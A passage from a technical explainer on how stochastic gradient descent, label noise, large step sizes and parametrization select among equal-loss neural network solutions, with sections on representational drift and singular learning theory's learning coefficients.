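=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell-\nabla L\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\mathbb E$ denotes an average. The middle term is Barrett and Dherin's correction, which vanishes on the floor. The last term is the effect of gradient noise. With label noise at a perfect fit, the average in the last term is $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}H$, so the term equals $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\operatorname{tr}H$. The jitter calculation gave the same expression.

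The agreement fails when the gradient noise has constant strength, because the last term is then the same everywhere and predicts no preference. Yet constant noise pulled the learner towards wide stretches in the previous section, and Li and colleagues derive that pull rigorously. The claim by Ziyin and colleagues that learning algorithms prefer solutions with the smallest gradient fluctuations is therefore too broad.

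Averaging and approximation also limit these results. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives a related correction for SGD, but *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) notes that this correction holds on average over a full pass through the data and does not describe a few particular steps. Arditi and colleagues say it is not yet clear when minimizing the entropic loss correctly predicts what SGD finds.

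### Broken symmetries and aligned representations

A symmetry is a change of parameters that leaves the loss the same on every example. Rescaling a unit is a continuous symmetry because you can rescale by any amount, while swapping two units is a discrete one. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the entropic loss keeps a continuous symmetry only if it preserves the sum of squared parameters, as a rotation does. Rescaling changes that sum, so the entropic loss does not keep it, but it does keep swaps and sign flips.

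Among rescaled versions of the same network, noise moves training toward the one in which the gradients on a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large on average. For example, a linear unit with 100 independent inputs of variance 1, incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $a$ has output $a\,(w\cdot x)$. Under label noise, the squared gradients are proportional to $100a^2$ for the incoming weights and $\|w\|^2$ for the outgoing one, so they are equal when $\|w\| = 10|a|$. Weight decay alone would make $\|w\|$ equal to $|a|$, and a network trained with both label noise and weight decay settles in between.

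Ziyin and colleagues use this result to explain why separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, an observation called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They consider two deep linear networks trained on the same noisy data, except that each network's inputs may have undergone a different invertible transformation. At the minimum of the entropic loss, with tiny steps and no weight decay, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other apart from a rotation and a change of scale. Infinitely many solutions with the same loss lack this property, because the next layer can undo any invertible distortion of a hidden layer.

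The match disappears when training uses weight decay but no entropic term. Braun and colleagues found that the smallest possible weights fix the similarity of a two-layer linear network's internal activity. The two results are compatible because weight decay fixes that similarity for one presentation of the data, whereas the entropic solution is the same for every invertible transformation.

In experiments, two six-layer networks that received differently transformed images of digits became almost perfectly aligned, including when the activation was tanh, although the theorem covers only linear networks. Ziyin and colleagues also found partial alignment between two large image-recognition networks, but they did not vary the noise, so they could not show that it caused the alignment.

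### When noise leads to sharper solutions

Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian if all outputs are equally noisy. If some outputs are noisier than others, the gradient noise is no longer proportional to the Hessian, and the network may end up at a sharper solution.

Ziyin and colleagues calculate the outcome for a two-layer linear network. Suppose it must reproduce its two inputs as outputs. If both outputs have equal label noise, the entropic term selects a solution with the smallest possible trace. Their formula gives a trace 2.3 times the minimum if one output's noise variance is a hundredth of the other's, and 18 times the minimum if it is a ten-thousandth. Reducing the gradient noise on the noisier output requires weights that make the network more sensitive elsewhere.

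In simulations by Ziyin and colleagues, more balanced noise gave flatter solutions, as the theory predicts. In runs that ended in sharp solutions, however, the last phase of sharpening raised the entropic term, which the theory cannot explain. They attribute this to effects of higher order in the step size. They also suggest that language models may be prone to sharpening because some words are much easier to predict than others, but they do not test this.

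### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also drive a network into a simpler version of itself. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from parameter settings that SGD can never leave. If a unit's incoming weights, offset and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation gives 0 for 0, then every gradient on those parameters is zero and the unit stays off. Two units in the same layer with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each has 200 units that could get stuck in the first way and 9,900 same-layer pairs that could get stuck in the second.

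Chen and colleagues show that noise can pull a network into these traps, because the noise shrinks as the network gets closer. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so after 100 steps the average weight has grown about 130-fold. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so a run with 50 of each leaves it at about half a percent of its original size. Most runs approach zero, and the average grows only because of rare runs in which the weight becomes very large.

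For a single parameter $\theta$ with a trap at zero, the condition for attraction is

$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0 .$$

Here $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at the trap, and $D(\theta)$ is the strength of the random movement, which is proportional to the step size divided by the sample size. If $L''(0)$ is negative, the loss curves downwards away from the trap and the gradient pushes the network out, but strong enough noise still keeps it there. SGD can then settle at a point that is not a minimum of the loss.

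In that case the noise worsens performance, so it is not moving the network among solutions of equal loss. The equal-loss case arises when the other units already fit the data. A redundant unit close to zero then has no systematic gradient in either direction, so $L''(0)=0$, and by this condition any amount of label noise attracts it to the trap. With clean labels and a perfect fit, no noise remains to attract it. Chen and colleagues also report signs of collapse in trained deep networks, with units that have vanished or become copies of one another.

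### Large steps without noise

Step size can affect which solution a network reaches even if every step uses all the data. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For a target of 1, the loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, and the perfect solutions form the curve $ab=1$. Writing $r=ab-1$ for the current error, one step changes the parameters to $a-\eta rb$ and $b-\eta ra$, and therefore

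$$a^2-b^2\quad\text{becomes}\quad(a^2-b^2)(1-\eta^2r^2).$$

In gradient flow, the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ never changes. With finite steps, it shrinks slightly at each step until the error reaches zero. Consistent with this, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps lead to solutions with smaller $a^2+b^2$, which are also flatter. Their correction changes the path a network takes to zero error but cannot move a network that has already reached it.

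Steps that are too large for the floor have a stronger effect. On a floor with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the height $y$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the floor by more than the last, and the network cannot settle there. Starting from $a=3$ and $b=0$, gradient flow ends near $(3.02,\,0.33)$, where the curvature is 9.2. With a step size of 0.1, the final curvature is 9.1. With a step size of 0.25, no solution with a curvature above 8 is stable. The parameters jump back and forth across the curve, the imbalance shrinks with every jump, and the run ends near $(2.34,\,0.43)$, where the curvature is 5.7.

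In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that gradient descent on neural networks typically reaches this limit, which they called the edge of stability. The largest curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ during training and then stays near that value. Later work by Cohen and others describes the average path through the oscillations as a smooth curve called a central flow. The network moves for the same reason as under label noise. When it is displaced from the solutions of minimum loss, the loss decreases towards regions of lower curvature. Here instability causes the displacement, so the movement towards lower curvature stops once the curvature is low enough for training to be stable. Large steps without noise therefore only limit the largest curvature, whereas label noise can keep lowering the trace after the largest curvature has fallen below that limit.

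### The objection that flatness depends on the parametrization

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected to explanations based on flatness because one can make a solution arbitrarily sharp without changing its function. If the pass-through unit has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, the trace is 100.01 instead of 2, but the output is the same for every input. Ziyin and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of symmetries. Flatness therefore cannot be a property of the function alone, or of the algorithm if rescaled versions count as the same algorithm.

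The objection is right about functions, but it does not show that SGD has no bias. SGD updates the parameters themselves, and rescaling a unit changes those updates. Under label noise, SGD drifts from the unit with weights 10 and 0.1 to the balanced one. A comparison of two connected mechanisms should therefore use the flattest version of each that training can reach, not an arbitrary version.

Rewriting a network can still change which solution the noise moves it towards. Arditi and colleagues trained residual networks to reproduce their inputs. Each layer in these networks adds a correction to its input. They also trained a version in which each layer's correction matrix was written as a product of two trainable matrices. Both versions could represent exactly the same functions and started with the same nonzero corrections. Under label noise, the corrections shrank towards zero in the rewritten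 version but not in the original.

The difference arises because each factor's gradient in the rewritten network is proportional to the other factor, so all the gradient noise disappears when both factors are zero. In the original network, noise remains when the correction is zero. Similarly, a gene circuit's robustness depends on which changes mutation can make to its DNA, as well as on how the circuit works.

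The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects how strongly training is biased toward flat solutions. Many training runs use momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. Damian and colleagues calculate that momentum multiplies the strength of this bias by $1/(1-\beta)$. For the common value $\beta=0.9$, the factor is 10, the same as if the step size were ten times larger.

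Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends Barrett and Dherin's kind of analysis to Adam. Ziyin and colleagues note that unequal step sizes break the rotation symmetries that ordinary SGD leaves intact.

A rough calculation indicates how Adam's drift might differ from SGD's. If the labels are noisy and each parameter's step size adapts to the noise but changes slowly, the jitter calculation gives a drift that lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries themselves. For example, one mechanism might have a single sensitive parameter, with a diagonal entry of 4, while another has three moderately sensitive parameters, with entries of 1 each. The sums are 4 and 3, but the sums of square roots are 2 and 3. If a path of equal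 loss connects the two mechanisms and nothing along it blocks the drift, SGD would drift towards the second and Adam towards the first.

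## Linear networks in which the selected solution can be calculated

Each layer of a linear network multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network multiplies its input by the product of those matrices. For some tasks, researchers can therefore write down every solution with the lowest loss, calculate which one noise should favour, and train networks to check whether they reach it. Arditi and colleagues did this for the very simple task of copying the input.

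The two layers in the residual networks multiply by $W_1=I+C_1$ and $W_2=I+C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are trainable correction matrices and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The desired output is the input $x$ plus a fresh random error $\varepsilon$ at every step. Because the errors average to zero, the best function copies the input exactly, which requires $W_2W_1=I$. Setting both corrections to zero achieves this, but so does any pair of layers that cancel each other. For example, the first layer could double every number and the second halve it, or the first could rotate the input by 40 degrees and the second rotate it back.

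These solutions, like most in the rest of this section, are rescalings and rotations of one computation, rather than different algorithms in the sense that Euclid's two methods are. But they differ in how strongly noise affects them, as the balanced and lopsided units did in the first section, and that is enough for training to select some of them over others.

### One number per layer

In one dimension, the perfect solutions are the pairs $w_1=w$ and $w_2=1/w$. The loss here is the squared error, without the factor of one half used in the previous section. At a perfect solution the remaining error is $\varepsilon$, so the gradients are $-2\varepsilon x/w$ for the first weight and $-2\varepsilon xw$ for the second. If $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and both have variance 1, the mean squared gradient is

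$$4\left(w^2+\frac1{w^2}\right).$$

The mean squared gradient is 36.4 at $w=3$ and falls to its minimum of 8 at $w=1$ and $w=-1$, the two points where SGD settles. The entropic term is the mean squared gradient multiplied by $\eta/4B$. With the step size of 0.01 and batch size of 1 that Arditi and colleagues used, the entropic term is 0.091 at $w=3$ and 0.020 at the two minima.

The same result follows without the entropic approximation. As in Barrett and Dherin's example, each training step multiplies the imbalance $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2g^2$, where $g$ is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the product $w_1w_2$. Here, label noise keeps the imbalance shrinking after the network has reached a perfect solution.

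*Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the imbalance then tends to zero if the steps are not too large and the product can be treated as fixed while the imbalance changes. On the curve of perfect solutions, $g^2$ averages 4, so a step size of 0.01 reduces the imbalance by about 0.04% per step. Reducing the imbalance from 8.9, its value at $w=3$, to 0.1 takes roughly 11,000 steps.

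### The fourth-root law

With $d$ inputs and outputs, some outputs can have noisier labels than others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the label noise on output $i$, and let these variances average 1. The inputs are independent and have variance 1. Suppose first that $W_1$ multiplies coordinate $i$ by $a_i$ and $W_2$ divides it by $a_i$. The mean squared gradient, summed over all the weights, is

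$$4d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(a_i^2+\frac{\lambda_i}{a_i^2}\right).$$

The first term comes from the second layer, whose gradients are proportional to the hidden values it receives. The second comes from the first layer, whose gradients are proportional to the output errors as carried back through $W_2$. A noisy output therefore favours a small weight in the second layer, even though the first layer then needs a large one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2a_i-2\lambda_i/a_i^3=0$, so

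$$a_i=\lambda_i^{1/4}.$$

For layers of any form, the mean squared gradient depends on $W_1$ only through $G=W_1^{\mathsf T}W_1$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the label noise, the sum becomes $4d\,[\operatorname{tr}G+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma G^{-1})]$, and Arditi and colleagues prove that its only minimum is at $G^2=\Sigma$. The singular values of $W_1$, the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, must therefore be the fourth roots of the noise variances. Rotating or reflecting the hidden values does not change $G$, so the law allows any rotation or reflection that $W_2$ reverses.

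If two outputs have noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the singular values are about 1.12 and 0.80 in the first layer and 0.89 and 1.26 in the second. The mean squared gradient is then 30.4, which is 5% lower than the 32 for the obvious solution, in which both corrections are zero and each layer leaves its input unchanged. Selection therefore favours the slightly distorted solution.

### What the networks learned

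When all outputs are equally noisy, every singular value should be 1, which makes each layer a rotation or reflection. Arditi and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs from 16 random starts, for 2 million steps each. The learned layers came close to this form but were generally not close to zero correction. The rotation a network learned depended partly on its starting weights, and larger starting corrections led to a wider range of angles.

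Weight decay penalizes the corrections, so among all these rotations it favours the one with no correction. With weight decay, the runs moved close to that solution unless they had reached the part of the equal-loss set where the first layer reverses orientation, as a mirror does. Some runs with large starting corrections ended there. Such a layer cannot change gradually into an ordinary rotation without passing through a matrix that has no inverse, which no second layer could undo. In this part of the set, the penalty is smallest when the first layer is a single reflection, which the second layer cancels. This is the higher-dimensional version of settling at $-1$ instead of $1$, and it leaves a penalty that the zero-correction solution does not have.

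For unequal noise, five runs with 16 inputs gave singular values very close to the fourth roots. Weight decay moved them towards 1, again by about the predicted amount, though in theory it never moves them all the way. In the example, the values of 1.12 and 0.80 become 1.09 and 0.88 if the penalty coefficient equals $\eta d/B$, the quantity that sets the strength of the entropic term. They become 1.02 and 0.97 if the penalty is ten times as strong.

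In a three-layer network, the noise affects the singular values of the first and last layers only through factors proportional to $\lambda_i^{1/4}$ and $\lambda_i^{-1/4}$, respectively. The middle layer can only rotate its input and scale every direction equally, because the first layer alone and the first two layers together must stretch the input in the same proportions. For the same two noise variances, the predicted singular values are 1.13 and 0.80 in the first layer, both 0.98 in the middle, and 0.90 and 1.27 in the last. Six runs with 16 inputs and 1.5 million steps agreed with the calculation, as did six runs each of four-layer and five-layer networks with 8 inputs and the same number of steps.

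### Rewriting the weights to change the outcome

In the factored version of these networks, introduced in the previous section, each correction is a product of two trainable matrices. The network can represent the same functions as the unfactored version, but its gradient noise disappears at the perfect solution where all the factors are zero. Arditi and colleagues prove that it disappears at no other perfect solution.

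They trained both versions without weight decay, starting from identical nonzero corrections. They used 16 inputs and 800,000 steps, with six runs for each kind of noise. In the factored version, the corrections from the two layers together ended at about 0.2% of the size of the input. In the original version, they ended at 91% with equal noise and 120% with unequal noise. Every network copied its input with an error of less than 1%, so the original networks made large changes in one layer and cancelled them in the next.

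The contrast persisted in networks with ReLU, an activation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The corrections fell to about 0.3% of the input's size in the factored version and stayed above 80% in the other. The two ReLU networks were matched less exactly at the start, because they had matching matrices but did not necessarily compute the same function. Among the results for this task, the collapse to zero comes closest to a change of mechanism, because the layers stop transforming the input and let it pass through. It also fits Chen and colleagues' account of stochastic collapse, since SGD cannot leave the point where all the factors are zero.

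Aladrah and colleagues turn this effect into a design method. Someone who wants training to favour particular weights can write each weight as a function of two parameters whose gradients vanish at the desired values. To favour weights of 1 and $-1$, they use

$$w=\tfrac12\,v\,(3u^2-v^2+3).$$

The derivatives of $w$ with respect to $u$ and $v$ are $3uv$ and $\tfrac32(u^2-v^2+1)$. Both are zero at $u=0$, $v=\pm1$, where $w=\pm1$, so noise cannot move a weight that has reached either of these points.

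One test of the formula used a model from physics in which 60 magnets can each point up or down and every pair has a coupling of 1 or $-1$. The task was to recover the 1,770 couplings from 1,062 measurements of total energy, too few to determine them by fitting alone. Over ten runs of 300,000 steps, the new formula recovered every coupling to within rounding error, as did ordinary weights with an explicit penalty for values other than $\pm1$. Without the penalty, ordinary weights were wrong by about 0.5 per coupling.

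This shows that the choice of parametrization can replace a penalty, but the test was favourable. Aladrah and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its results with the true couplings, and all ten runs used the same couplings, measurements and starting weights. Only the new formula received noisy targets, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the formula. The solutions also agree only on the training arrangements of the magnets and differ on new ones.

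### Where the prediction fails

The fourth-root law assumes that the inputs vary equally in every direction. Arditi and colleagues also derived a prediction for inputs that vary unequally, and tested it with two inputs and eight runs per setting. For both the inputs and the label noise, the larger variance was 3, 5 or 10 times the smaller. The learned layers matched the prediction well when the direction of greatest input variance was parallel or perpendicular to the direction of greatest label noise. At 45 degrees the match was noticeably worse, and the discrepancy grew with the ratio of the variances.

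Finite step size does not seem to explain the discrepancy. It remained when the researchers reduced the step from 0.02 to 0.005 and lengthened training from 400,000 to 6.4 million steps to compensate, and they do not explain it. No theorem guarantees the prediction in this setting. The jitter calculation in the previous section agreed with the entropic term when the gradient noise was proportional to the Hessian, but unequal label noise breaks that proportionality. The close agreement in the simpler cases may therefore depend on their symmetry.

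The theory also includes only the first correction for finite steps. The experiments used plain SGD with a constant step size and new data at every step, so they don't show what happens with a fixed dataset, momentum, or an optimizer such as Adam.

### Flat, robust and low-noise solutions

For this task, the flattest solutions are the rotations and reflections, whatever the label noise. Unequal noise leads to a sharper solution, as in the example by Ziyin and colleagues in the previous section. With noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the trace of the Hessian at that sharper solution is about 7% above the minimum.

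In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) calculate the trace at the minimum of the entropic loss for linear networks of any depth, with any linear target. The trace grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, at least as fast as the square root of that ratio and at most in proportion to it.

The selected trace does not depend on the starting weights. A network that starts out flatter than the selected solution gets sharper during training, and one that starts out sharper gets flatter, so the direction of change alone is weak evidence of which solutions SGD selects. To check that noise caused the sharpening, Xu and colleagues switched a linear network with unequal label noise from SGD to gradients computed on all the data, and the sharpening stopped. Unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in several small nonlinear networks,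 including a transformer. The effect levelled off when the noise was very unequal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to training too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

In these linear networks, flatter solutions are also more robust to errors in the weights. Braun and colleagues calculate the expected loss of a two-layer network after small random errors in its weights. If the errors have the same variance in every weight, the part of the loss that differs between solutions is proportional to the trace. SGD with unequal label noise therefore does not select the most robust solution, whereas a large population on a neutral set concentrates where mutations do least damage. Random errors in the inputs affect all these solutions equally, because their effect depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same for every network that computes the same function.

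Braun and colleagues' calculation also gives a condition under which networks that compute the same function must have the same representations. They measure the similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ inside a network by the dot product of their hidden values, which equals $x^{\mathsf T}Gx'$. Any two networks with the same $G$ therefore have the same similarities, even if no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. If a network must be as robust as possible to errors in its weights, the training inputs and targets determine all the similarities.

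Under the fourth-root law, the similarities also depend on the label noise. In the example, an input of length 1 has a squared length of 1.26 in the hidden layer if it lies along the noisier coordinate, and 0.63 if it lies along the other. Two networks could copy their inputs equally well but differ in their internal similarities because one was trained on noisier labels for some outputs. A researcher who compared only their hidden layers might wrongly conclude that they had learned different tasks.

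The link between robustness and simple representations extends at least partly to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU units from eight random starts, then altered them while keeping the function exactly the same. They rescaled units, added units with no effect on the output, or duplicated units and halved their outgoing weights. Errors in the weights harmed all the altered networks more than the originals. Among the altered networks, those with duplicated units were harmed least, because errors in the two copies partly average out.

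### Representations that keep drifting

The fourth-root law does not determine the rotation of the hidden values, so noise could keep changing it after training has settled everything else. Neuroscientists have observed a similar effect in animals, called representational drift, in which the brain activity representing a stimulus changes over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) calculates the rate of drift in a linear network trained to copy its input, with weight decay but without label noise.

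Weight decay keeps the gradient noise from vanishing in this case. If the inputs have variance 1 and the penalty has strength $\gamma$, the best network outputs $(1-\gamma)x$ instead of $x$, so a small error remains on every example. Each example's gradient therefore pushes the network slightly off the equal-loss set. From there, the gradients on later examples have a small component along the set, which rotates the hidden values slightly in a random direction. These rotations add up to a random walk that favours no orientation, much like neutral drift in a population.

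For $n$ independent, normally distributed inputs, the rate of this random walk, defined as half the mean squared angle that a representation turns per step, is

$$\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2).$$

Without weight decay, the drift rate is zero because the network copies its inputs exactly and no error remains. Doubling the step size makes the drift eight times as fast, but label noise reduces imbalance only four times as fast. With 10 inputs, step size $\eta=0.005$ and weight decay $\gamma=0.04$, values that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used in simulations, a representation takes about 200 billion steps to turn by a typical angle of one radian. With 3 inputs, $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, it takes about 7 million steps.

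The representation of a stimulus drifts more slowly when the stimulus appears more often, both in the calculation and in the simulations. This agrees with a 2021 report by Schoonover and colleagues that responses to familiar odours drifted less in the brain area that processes smells. The model shows that sampling noise is enough to produce this pattern, but noise in the connections between neurons can also cause drift, so the agreement does not show which kind of noise causes the drift in the brain.

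Drift also makes a network's hidden values harder to read. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden layer, then moved the network's weights at random through its equal-loss set. The decoder soon failed because it stayed fixed while the first layer changed. The network's output stayed the same because its second layer changed to compensate.

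## How much parameter space each mechanism occupies

Bayes' rule changes the probability of each hypothesis when new data arrive. It multiplies the old probability $p_i$ by $\ell_i$, the probability of the data under hypothesis $i$, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\ell_i}{\sum_j p_j\ell_j}.$$

This is the replicator equation for separate generations without mutation, with probabilities as population shares and $\ell_i$ as fitness. If two hypotheses make identical predictions, every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same number. If one starts out three times as probable as the other, it stays three times as probable after any number of observations.

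In a neural network, each parameter setting is a separate hypothesis, so a mechanism corresponds to a region of hypotheses. The settings around a perfect solution run nearly the same mechanism but fit the data slightly less well, and new observations gradually lower their probability. A region loses more probability if the fit worsens faster with distance from the perfect solution.

Take two perfect solutions in a model with one parameter. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. At a distance $w$ from the solution, suppose that the loss is higher by $w^2$ in the first region and by $w^4$ in the second. After 1,000 observations, a setting at distance 0.1 in the first region has typically kept $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, of its probability relative to the perfect solution. Its counterpart in the second region has kept 90%. If all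 settings were equally probable at the start, the totals after $n$ observations are proportional to

$$\int e^{-nw^2}dw=\sqrt{\pi/n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int e^{-nw^4}dw\approx1.81\,n^{-1/4}.$$

The odds in favour of the second region are about 6 to 1 after 1,000 observations and 32 to 1 after a million. The two perfect solutions themselves remain equally probable throughout. The second region gains for much the same reason that a robust type gains in a population, except that its variants come from the prior (the starting probabilities) rather than from copying errors.

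### Watanabe's free energy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, extends this calculation to models with many parameters. Its central quantity is the free energy $F_n$, the negative logarithm of the integral of prior times likelihood over the parameter space. The lower the free energy of a region, the more probability it has after $n$ observations. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give Watanabe's formula for large $n$, in which two terms dominate:

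$$F_n\approx n\,L_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n.$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss at the best parameters, and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The full formula also subtracts a smaller term, $(m-1)\log\log n$, and adds one that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number. The formula holds if the observations are independent, the model depends smoothly on its parameters, and some technical conditions are met.

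The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. The volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. In the example, the width of this region is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ around the first solution and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ around the second, so the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, the coefficient is $d/2$. A direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing to the coefficient.

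Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply the formula to a small region around each of two competing solutions. If the solutions behave identically on the data, their loss terms cancel, and the odds between the regions grow roughly as $n$ to the power of the difference in their coefficients. With a million data points and coefficients that differ by 0.5, the odds are

$$(10^6)^{0.5}=1{,}000\text{ to }1,$$

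leaving aside the multiplicity and the bounded term. They would be 100 to 1 with 10,000 data points and 10,000 to 1 with a hundred million. If the coefficients and multiplicities are equal, the odds do not keep growing. A difference in curvature alone then gives a fixed preference, as it did for the single learner in a valley.

By the same formula, a mechanism with a higher loss can be more probable than another if its coefficient is lower. Suppose its loss is 0.001 higher and its coefficient is 5 lower. Its disadvantage grows as $0.001n$ and its advantage as $5\log n$, so it remains more probable until there are about 54,500 data points. Murfet and Troiani point out that the posterior (the probabilities after the data) can shift from one region to another in this way as data accumulate.

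### Programs with read errors

Most networks are too complicated to calculate their learning coefficients by hand, but small programs make it easier to study how the coefficient relates to a mechanism. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal Turing machine simulates other machines by reading their tables from a description tape.

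Murfet and Troiani turn these tables into points in a continuous space. In a "noisy code", each table entry has a probability for every value it could take, and the universal machine draws a new value whenever it reads the entry. These probabilities are the parameters, and an ordinary program is a point where each entry has one definite value. An error syndrome is a particular pattern of read errors during a run. A read error affects only one reading of an entry, whereas a mutation would alter every reading.

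The structure of a program determines which error syndromes change its output, and those syndromes determine the shape of the loss around the program. Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways in which a single read error of type $i$ makes the output wrong for input $x$. If errors of type $i$ have a small probability $w_i$, the probability of a wrong output is about $\sum_i w_ig_i(x)$. Up to constant factors, the loss rises as the average square of the probability of a wrong output, so to second order it behaves like

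$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i\,g_i(x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

If each type of error affects the outputs independently of the others, the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions and the learning coefficient takes its highest value, $d/2$. It can be lower if some errors are harmless or if several have overlapping effects. The loss also depends on how a program divides its work. If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate rules, an error in one set of rules never affects the outputs for the other group, so the loss has no second-order terms that combine errors from the two sets.

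Murfet and Troiani analyse a program that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. The program moves right past any Bs and stops in an accepting state when it finds an A. Its table allows 30 types of read error. When the program runs for two steps on every input of one or two letters, 24 of the 30 types never change the output on their own. The other six have partly overlapping effects, so the loss curves upwards in only four independent directions. One of these directions corresponds to a single table entry, which keeps the program in its accepting state while it reads an A.

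A second program solves the same task differently, erasing letters as it goes and turning left once it has found an A. Murfet and Troiani compare the two programs on only one type of error, in the entry that makes the program accept on reading an A. The coefficient for this error is 1/2 in both programs. The example shows how to relate a program to the geometry around it, but not which of the two programs the posterior would favour.

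### Why error correction can lower the learning coefficient

Some programs can correct errors while they run. Suppose that a program still gives the right output after any $C$ or fewer read errors of $d$ specified types. A wrong output then requires at least $C+1$ errors. If each type has a probability of about $w$, the probability of a wrong output is at most proportional to $w^{C+1}$, and the loss rises no faster than $w^{2(C+1)}$. It therefore stays below $\varepsilon$ as long as all $d$ error probabilities are below roughly $\varepsilon^{1/(2(C+1))}$. These settings occupy a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/(2(C+1))}$, which gives

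$$\lambda\le\frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

The relation is an upper bound because other settings may have low loss too, which would add to the volume. For the 24 harmless types of error in the example, $C=1$, so the bound falls from 12 to 6. Two of these errors together can still produce a wrong output.

The bound applies only if the specified errors are the only ones that can occur. Murfet and Troiani do not claim that it holds for the full parameter space, where an error in writing the final state always comes too late to correct. Error correction also uses parts of the table that would otherwise be idle, so errors in those parts can start to matter. If a program gains the ability to correct one error but its relevant error types increase from 10 to 30, the bound rises from 5 to 7.5. With 30 types, the program would have to correct three errors at a time for the bound to fall below 5.

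### Learning coefficients and program length

The learning coefficient is also related to an older measure of simplicity, program length. The Solomonoff distribution gives each bit string a probability by summing $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs whose output begins with that string, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Strings that a short program can produce are therefore probable.

In their paper on this distribution, Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that imitates a Bayesian model. It picks a region of parameter space at random, uses the centre of the region to generate a data point, and then narrows the region as it generates more. The probability that this program produces a given dataset is within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}\approx5.2$ of the dataset's probability under the Bayesian model. The program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, so the data's probability $M$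 under the Solomonoff distribution cannot be much smaller. This gives

$$-\log M\le F_n+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on neither $n$ nor the data. The left-hand side is the length of an ideal code for the data, and under Watanabe's conditions the limit on it contains the term $\lambda\log n$. With a million data points, lowering the learning coefficient by 0.5 lowers the limit on this length by about 10 bits, which corresponds to the same odds of 1,000 to 1. However, the result is only an upper limit, since some unrelated program might describe the data much more briefly. The coefficient is also that of the model as a whole, so the theorem does not rank the mechanisms within it.

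### Does SGD sample solutions by volume?

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting, whereas SGD has only one setting at a time. The volume calculations would still predict training results if SGD reached each region with its posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like a standard posterior sampling method if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that a suitably chosen constant step size can make SGD approximate the posterior. Its analysis assumes that SGD moves around a single optimum, so it does not cover which of several distant solutions SGD reaches.

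Gradient noise usually violates the first paper's conditions, and SGD can then behave very differently from the posterior. For the pass-through unit with weights $w$ and $a$, all perfect solutions lie on the curve $wa=1$ and have the same learning coefficient, 1/2. With a uniform prior, the posterior density along the curve is proportional to $1/\sqrt{w^2+a^2}$, so it is only 2.1 times as high at $(1,1)$ as at $(3,\,1/3)$, however much data there is. SGD with label noise, by contrast, drifts to the balanced unit, where $w=a$.

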